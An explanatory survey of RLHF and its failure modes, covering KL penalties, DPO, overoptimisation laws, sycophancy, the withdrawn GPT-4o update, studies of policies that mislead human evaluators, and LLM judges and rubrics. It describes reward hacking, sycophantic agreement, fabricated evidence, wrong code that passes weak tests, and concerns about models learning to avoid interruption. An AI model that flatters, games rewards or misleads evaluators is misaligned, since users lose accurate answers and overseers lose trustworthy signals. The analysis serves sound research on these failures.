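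*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the KL penalty changes the nature of the problem. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. If a reward model scored one joke slightly above a thousand others, the best policy would tell that joke every time someone asked for one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Even a perfect reward and perfect exploration would not prevent it, because telling any other joke would lower the expected reward.

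With the penalty, the best policy has the form of a Bayesian update of the starting model, as the previous section showed. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the reward as evidence and training as a way to bring the policy closer to the posterior, the updated distribution. This view separates the choice of a target distribution from the problem of sampling from it. Developers can train a policy to approximate the target, or leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable responses.

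They support this view with two observations. Maximising reward without a KL penalty has often made text less fluent and more repetitive. Some methods that bring the model closer to a target distribution also do about as well as RLHF, even though these methods are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They infer that RLHF works because it approximates a good distribution, and that maximising reward is incidental.

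That inference looks weaker now that many developers of reasoning models train without the penalty and still get large improvements. Both descriptions also fit the mathematics, since subtracting the penalty from the reward turns the objective back into ordinary reward maximisation. At a β as low as InstructGPT's, the penalty barely changes the ideal policy, so the two descriptions lead to almost the same result.

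The researchers also acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on settings such as β.

### The same objective without reinforcement learning

DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF but fits the policy directly to people's comparisons of responses. ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* takes this as evidence that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from an environment as it acts. For example, a robot can learn that ice is slippery by stepping on it. In RLHF, a reward model fitted beforehand scores the responses the policy writes. Unless people make new comparisons, training the policy adds no information about what they prefer.

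Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, argues that DPO is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. Its update can be written as a policy gradient with a reward of +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, with extra weight on pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order. Unlike a standard policy gradient, however, DPO uses responses from a fixed dataset rather than from the current policy.

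Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why that should matter if new samples bring no new human judgements. They proved that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO find the same policies when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences, so fitting a reward model first would add a step without changing the result.

Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts gave a different result. They used DPO's loss throughout and changed only the data. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original comparisons ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

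| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% |
| DPO on the fixed comparisons | 49.7% |
| A second pass of DPO over the same comparisons | 52.2% |
| Online training, starting from the imitation model | 56.1% |
| Online training, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% |

Several explanations failed further tests. If extra samples simply made optimisation easier, adding more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the data barely changed the result. The benefit also didn't depend on varied comparisons, since it remained when all of them came from one model.

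Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and they call this difference a generation–verification gap. They illustrate it with a maze. A few examples can teach someone that a valid route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Learning the route directly from comparisons requires examples that show which way to turn at every junction, whereas reinforcement learning can start from the simple rule and work out the turns.

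DPO avoids the reinforcement learning algorithm, but the policy must still learn from the data to give each token a probability that reflects how good the rest of the response is likely to be. RLHF first fits a simpler function, the reward model, and then considers only policies that score well on it, so it has less to learn from the human comparisons.

Reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging is simpler than writing in this task. The team also tried to remove this gap in difficulty in two ways. It first limited summaries to two words, which brings the task close to a contextual bandit. DPO's win rate was then 21.9%, and online training raised it only to 23.2%. Next, it scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary that the models could not see. This made judging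 about as hard as writing, since both required knowing the reference text. Online training lowered the score slightly, from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of DPO raised it to 0.358.

This is good evidence that the benefit depends on the task, but it comes from small models writing summaries, evaluated mostly by GPT-4o. The paper says only that this explanation had the least evidence against it. Both sides of the comparison used the same loss, so the benefit is attributable to fresh samples and a separate reward model. The experiments show that the two-stage procedure has value, but not that it needs PPO or any other particular algorithm.

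Karpathy's argument about poems is similar but applies to people, who find it easier to choose a good response than to write one. DPO also benefits from this difference, because it learns from the same choices. The gap that Swamy and colleagues describe arises later, when networks learn from those choices, so it can explain why RLHF sometimes does better than DPO.

### Reward or advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the learned function is a reward. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward earned in each. Knox and colleagues think people also consider what the behaviour leads to.

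Suppose a walker loses one point per step until reaching a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2, so by the usual assumption people should be equally likely to choose either. Most would choose the steps towards the goal. The other walker now has four more steps to go, and is four points worse off than with the best route. Knox and colleagues measure this shortfall with the optimal advantage:

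$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Q* is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and V* is the expected total from acting as well as possible from s onward. Subtracting V* from Q* gives zero for the best action and a negative number for any other. (The advantage in GRPO compares a response with the group's average instead of with the best possible action.) In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that this account fitted human choices better.

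Whether a score is a reward or an estimate of long-term value matters when a conversation has several turns. Developers usually train a chatbot on one reply at a time, as if the discount factor γ were 0, even though each reply affects what the user says next. If the score is a reward, a reply that asks a useful question gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible. If raters took that benefit into account, the score already includes it, and the policy can choose the highest-scoring reply at each turn. The two interpretations give the same result when the conversation ends after one response.

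Knox and colleagues tested the theory in small grid worlds with artificial preferences, not on language models. They found that treating an estimated advantage as a reward sometimes did harm. If the errors in the scores around a loop add up to a positive number, a policy that maximises the total score can keep circling and never finish. The same could happen if developers took a reward model fitted to single replies and added up its scores over a long task.

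### What the label means for long-term planning

Some AI safety researchers worry that reinforcement learning will produce models that pursue long-term plans people do not want. When rewards add up over many steps, training reinforces early actions that make later rewards easier to get, which could include acquiring resources or avoiding interruption. In single-response RLHF, the next prompt does not depend on the last response, so training never directly reinforces accepting a lower reward on one response to gain more on another.

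This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out deception or planning. A response that deceives the rater can earn a high reward immediately. One response can also contain tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, so training can reinforce planning within it. If Knox and colleagues are right, raters also consider the long term when they score a response, so a policy trained one turn at a time can learn to act on their foresight. Developers may also later use the model as an agent that works over hundreds of steps, where its behaviour could differ from anything they saw in training.

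Training an agent to use tools brings back most of the full reinforcement learning problem. The agent runs a command, reads output it did not write, and decides what to do next. It may change files it will need later, and a reward at the end reinforces the early actions that led to it. ICLR Blogposts makes an exception for such cases because the environment supplies new information. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage in these cases, though they did not test this. Giving every token equal credit would still be crude, but the task would no longer be a contextual bandit.

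Whether a method encourages long-term planning depends more on how long each training episode lasts and what the policy can change during it than on whether the method is called reinforcement learning.

### Since Karpathy's post

Karpathy wrote in August 2024 that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. Large-scale training with automatic checks soon followed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, published in 2025, trained for 10,400 steps, far more than the few hundred or few thousand that Karpathy thought a reward model could support. Reasoning models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, as The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* notes.

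Mathematics and code have clear checks, but Karpathy was asking about open-ended work. His examples were summarising an article, answering an ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python. Tests can now supply a reward for the rewritten code. For questions with a written reference answer, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rewarding reasoning by how probable it makes that answer. A joke has no correct answer to compare with, so developers still have to rely on a reward model or a judge.

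Karpathy has since criticised reward functions in general as unreliable and easy to game. He still expects reinforcement learning to grow, and sees promise in environments where models can act and observe the outcomes.

The table applies the four criteria to training on one response or one debate at a time, without tools. The structural objection applies to RLVR as much as to RLHF, but Karpathy's objection to proxy rewards does not apply to RLVR if the automatic check captures success.

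| | RLHF | RLVR | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do actions change later states? | Only by extending the response | Only by extending the response | Only by extending the response | Yes, if the opponent can reply |
| Does reward accumulate? | No, one score | No, one check | No, one verdict | Usually not, one final verdict |
| Does the policy explore? | Yes, through its own samples | Yes, through its own samples | Yes, through its own samples | Yes, through its own arguments |
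| Does the reward define success? | No, it predicts human choices | Yes, if the check is complete | No, the judge can be wrong | No, the judge can be wrong |
| Does the structural objection apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only partly, if there are several turns |
| Does the proxy objection apply? | Yes | No, unless the check is flawed | Yes | Yes |

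## How rewards from human feedback fail

RLHF can fail in the human labels, the reward model fitted to them, or the training against that model. Response length can cause problems in any of the three. A hurried rater may pick the longer of two summaries and miss an error in it, so the label is wrong. If raters choose well but the better response is usually the longer one, the reward model may learn to reward length. Or the reward model may score responses of ordinary length accurately, but training pushes the policy towards much longer responses, where the scores are unreliable.

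Mistaken labels and a policy that drifts toward text unlike the reward model's training data need different remedies. More careful raters can reduce the labeling mistakes, and stopping training early can limit the drift.

### Training past the peak

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth. They used this gold model to label the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score. Because the gold model defined quality, its labels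 were correct by construction, so any failure must have arisen after the labelling.

The team optimised with two methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

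Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

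Suppose a reinforcement learning run has the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. At that point d = 4.48, the KL divergence is 20.1, and the gold score peaks at βd = 1.79.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148.4 | 12.18 | 0 |

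Most of the benefit comes early. Beyond a KL divergence of 148, the policy would be worse than the model it started from.

The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in reward. KL divergence also does not put the two methods on a common scale, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same gain. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses uses only about 5.9 nats.

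Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not exploit the reward model any faster. That comparison covered only two sizes of GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The shape of the curve has held up better since 2022 than the specific numbers.

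### Why the score falls

Random error explains part of the shortfall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves of equal width, then picking responses with high proxy scores selects for errors that raise the score as much as for quality. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only 1 point above average on the gold score. But if random error were the only problem, the gold score would still keep rising, only more slowly.

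Because response quality fell, Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, such as answers much longer than those in its training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that reducing many qualities to one number gives very different responses the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both score highly, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

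Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not fix the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

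### Penalties, early stopping and fresh labels

The standard defence is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, the policy settled at different distances from the starting model, but its gold score at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

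Early stopping costs nothing, but developers need to know when to stop. In the experiment, researchers could see when the gold score peaked. In real training, developers see only the proxy score, which is still rising at that point, so they have to pay people to judge samples from the policy as it changes.

Fresh comparisons are another remedy. If k rounds of them each cover a distance of d/k, the formula predicts a total gain of

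$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

On the illustrative curve, covering the distance to the peak in four rounds would yield 4.28 instead of 1.79. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It also uses the formula at short distances, where it is least reliable. Even if these assumptions hold, fresh labels would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random error, which appears in α.

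Developers can also train several reward models and rely on a response's score only to the extent that the models agree. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites two studies of such ensembles, by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). Both report a benefit, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, and averaging their scores will not reveal it.

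### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but collecting four times as many did. Beyond that, they found no clean rule connecting the amount of data to the gold score, though Aouad and colleagues propose one.

Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and they carry no information about the rest. Only a share p of those responses will suit a new prompt, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of roughly 2pM candidates. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). A separate argument shows that a policy which moves a KL divergence of K from the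 starting model can gain at most σ√(2K). Together, the two limits give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The sensible distance for the policy to move is therefore around log(pM). Moving less leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and moving further optimizes for errors. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ceiling is 3.90σ. Doubling the comparisons raises it by about 4%, to 4.07σ.

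To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then found the best gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better than √(log M). Tests on the two larger proxies with noise-free labels favoured √(log M).

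The sharply diminishing return on data is therefore better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged model, without training any policies or using preferences from people. Reinforcement learning could bring out errors that rarely appear in the starting model's responses.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Both experiments treat the gold evaluator's choices as correct. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

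Sycophancy is the best documented failure. A sycophantic model endorses what the user seems to believe even when it is false, for example by confirming a mistaken calculation. Sharma and colleagues (2024) analyzed preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

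Shapira and colleagues worked out when training turns this tendency into more sycophancy. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Since the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), with β again the weight of the KL penalty, the rate of agreement changes by

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\ e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r/\beta}\big]}$$

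The covariance is positive if agreeing responses tend to receive larger multipliers. When the penalty is strong, the right-hand side is close to Cov(A, r)/β, and agreement increases if the average reward for agreeing is higher than the average reward for correcting. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the average.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the responses that agree, 90% earn 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually warm, earn 3. Agreeing earns less on average, and at β = 2 the best policy agrees only 26% of the time. At β = 0.5 it agrees 71% of the time, because the warm responses' probability is multiplied by e⁶, or about 400, before normalization.

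The reward model learns this bias from pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects. With unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreement earns the higher average reward exactly when the raters' log-odds of choosing it, averaged over these pairs, are positive. Raters can favour agreement in most pairs and still give correction the higher average reward. For example, if they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

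To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Correcting responses still scored higher on most prompts, so a policy could become more truthful overall while becoming more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

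Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. In the example at β = 0.5, a deduction of 0.86 would bring agreement back to 30%. They proved that the right deduction prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a detector that recognises when a response agrees with a false belief, even though users often only imply the belief. A policy trained against an imperfect detector can learn to exploit its errors, so part of the original problem returns.

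Raters may favour responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Chatbot users do both when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

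The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes, so the case does not show how much damage the clicks did by themselves.

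The checks before release had missed the problem for a related reason. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version, as one would expect if users reward agreement. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said that behavioural problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

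### Convincing without being correct

Human raters can also approve a wrong answer because it is well argued. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to produce such answers.

In one task the policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The team trained it against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. In the other task the policy wrote programs. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so it gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

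Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run the programs, earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether a response was written before or after training. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
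| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained policy invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often.

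They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance on these policies.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the reading task. The program cut each passage to 482 tokens before the policy read it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. Because the policy could not find most of the answers and the reward models could not check them, the policy could raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

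Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer policy and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, which suggests most of the gain came from providing the full text. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments.

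In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defended the design as realistic. They argued that many developers cannot afford to train on long texts and that people with little time cannot check a long article. But the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF without mentioning these restrictions.

The human results remain a valid measurement of the policies that Wen and colleagues trained, but they are poor evidence of how often competent RLHF produces such policies. They show what can happen when neither the policy nor the source of its reward has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a real danger on tasks that people cannot check. The programming result has withstood criticism better. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the program's length limit, but the critics would be somewhat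 surprised if such faults explained most of the programming effect.

### Disagreement, cost and delay

Even careful raters disagree. In the programming study, two people's judgements of the same programs correlated at only 0.63, although every program was either right or wrong.

Random disagreement among raters is easier to deal with than errors they share. If each rater independently picks the worse response a third of the time, a majority of 25 raters will be right about 96% of the time. In some of their experiments, Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gold score still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way. Adding raters doesn't remove an error that most of them make, such as a preference for agreement.

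Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could produce such shared errors. Raters who spend weeks on distressing material might come to prefer more emotionally validating replies, and colleagues doing the same work might shift in the same direction. The usual check, whether raters agree with one another, would not detect this. The paper includes a plan for testing the hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also review research in which disagreement reflects real differences in belief or background, which a single reward model cannot record. On subjective questions, models that kept individual raters' views separate sometimes outperformed models trained on the majority's choice.

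Better labels also take time and money. Wen and colleagues paid between $1.50 and $3 for a three-minute judgement about a passage. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons. Collecting that many human judgements at Wen and colleagues' rate would cost $450,000 to $900,000 and take 15,000 hours, or more than nine weeks for forty contractors working full time. A team that wanted that many new comparisons each time the policy changed would have to wait that long every round or use far fewer.

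## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward

A language model can do a rater's work at a fraction of the cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. At that price, a model could label Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset, 300,000 comparisons, for under $3,000. A model can also assess the policy's responses during training, so its verdict can serve directly as the reward, without a separately fitted reward model.

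Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas model labels are consistent but biased. The rule understates human bias, because people can share a preference for answers that agree with them. The bias in model labels matters more for training, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

### What the judge reads

A judge is a language model whose prompt contains the user's request, the policy's response and instructions for assessing it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instruct the judge to score the response with a whole number from 0 to 9. They tell it to consider first how precisely the response carries out the request, then its helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness. They also warn the judge that some responses may be written to manipulate it and should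 count as very poor. Markers show where the response begins and ends, because the judge receives everything as one stretch of text and could otherwise treat part of the response as an instruction.

Developers can give the judge a reference answer. In an example from Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide, the policy must solve a puzzle by inserting arithmetic signs to make an equation true. The training data stores a solution with each puzzle, and the grader, which supplies the reward, can read it. A reference makes the judge's task easier because it can compare two answers instead of working one out. Other judges receive general principles or a rubric for the specific prompt, and in debate the judge also reads an opponent's objections.

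### From text to a number

The simplest format is a pointwise score, a single number for a single response. Whole numbers are coarse, however. If a judge gives all eight responses to a prompt a 7, GRPO learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues therefore used the expected score,

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

where p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to score x, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the judge puts 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. The expected score is 7.1. For another response it puts 0.4 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.1 on 8, which gives 6.7. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, but the policy now receives a reason to prefer the first response.

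A judge can instead choose between two responses. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that models, like human raters, do this more reliably than they give absolute scores. A response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Comparing every pair takes more judgments than scoring each response once. Eight responses, for example, form 28 pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long.

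Judges also tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. To counter this, Ou and colleagues collect several votes on each pair and swap the order of the responses in half of them. Averaging the votes also reduces random error but, as with human raters, it does not reduce a bias that most of the votes share.

With a rubric, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program combines them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, uses a weighted average:

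$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where w_i is the importance of criterion i and s_i(y) is the judge's score for it, converted from a scale of 0 to 4 into a number between 0 and 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) sends the judge one criterion at a time and accepts "yes", "part" or "no". In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns a yes-or-no verdict on every item, which requires fewer calls to the model.

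Some rubrics also subtract points for mistakes. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) weights criteria at 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 according to severity, deducts penalties, and sets any negative total to zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost for a beginner. The rubric gives 1.0 for defining the term as the value of the best alternative given up, 0.6 for a concrete example and 0.3 for plain language. It deducts 0.6 for confusing opportunity cost with the price paid. The program adds up the points, divides the total by the maximum of 1.9, and passes the result to GRPO as the reward.

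| Response | Definition | Example | Plain language | Confusion | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.00 | +1.27 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.68 | +0.40 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | −1.48 |

If the judge wrongly accepts C's definition, C's reward rises to 1.00, and the advantages become +0.81 for A, +0.03 for B, +0.81 for C and −1.64 for D. Training now encourages C as strongly as the best answer, instead of mildly discouraging it. The mistake also removes nearly all the encouragement for B, which the judge assessed correctly.

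The weights can make the reward misleading even when every verdict is right. C earns almost half the available reward without a correct definition, because whoever wrote the rubric gave a good example and plain language together nearly as much weight as a correct definition.

### Constitutional AI and the origin of RLAIF

According to Lambert, the term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method the company still uses to train its Claude models. The method uses a constitution, a list of principles written by people, in two stages.

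In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, then revises its answer to fit a principle from the list. It revises the answer again using further principles, and developers fine-tune the model on the final revisions. In the second stage, a feedback model reads a prompt, one or more principles and two responses labelled A and B, and picks the response that better follows the principles. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. Developers now more often let the model explain its reasoning before it chooses.

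The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF, with a reward model fitted to the feedback model's choices instead of people's. A policy trained this way can exploit both the feedback model's mistakes and the reward model's mistakes in imitating it. Using the feedback model's verdict directly as the reward avoids the reward model's mistakes, but the feedback model must then run on every response.

Anthropic wanted people to be able to inspect the values a model learns. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the company contrasting the explicit values in a constitution with those left implicit in large numbers of human choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers still build in some of their own preferences when they choose the constitution's principles. Readers also cannot tell from a published principle how a feedback model will apply it to a difficult case.

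Another difficulty, according to *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), is that the principles in a single constitution must together cover most of what people want from a response, so they have to be broad. The paper instead proposes training a separate preference model for each of a larger number of specific principles, which makes it easier to see why a response scored well.

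*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that early studies found RLAIF matched or beat RLHF on benchmarks. Lambert notes that these studies mostly tested chat, and that later work covering more skills did best by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Companies still treat human data as a major advantage, although nobody has published a broad study of the right mix of human and AI data.

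### A rubric for every prompt

A constitution applies to all prompts, whereas a rubric usually applies to one. Lambert dates the growth of rubric rewards to late 2024 and 2025. In one of his examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts to exhibit. The rubric lists hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and softer principles, such as engaging language.

A language model generally writes the rubrics, because training needs thousands of them. In one template that Lambert reproduces, the model receives a science question and an ideal answer and is told to write 7 to 20 criteria. Criteria for essential facts can have a weight of up to 5, and those for common mistakes have a weight of −1 or −2.

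Better rubrics can produce better policies. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with the same recipe on rubrics from two generators, one of which revised its rubrics twice. The policy trained on the revised rubrics scored higher on HealthBench, a set of health questions, at every checkpoint tested. Experts wrote the test rubrics, so the higher scores did not come simply from meeting the criteria used in training. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite applied the rubrics in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge would also have scored higher on the test.

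Rubric grading can be cheap. The judge in *Autorubric* (2026) cost about $12 for 50 training steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt. That is 12,800 responses, at roughly $0.94 per thousand. The average training score, a proxy reward, rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

Dividing quality into criteria does not remove the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise this score by increasing only the bias.

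### Judges that reason first

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, whereas a conventional reward model outputs only a score. Writing lets the generative model work through the response before deciding. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that the same model can score responses, compare them and explain its verdicts.

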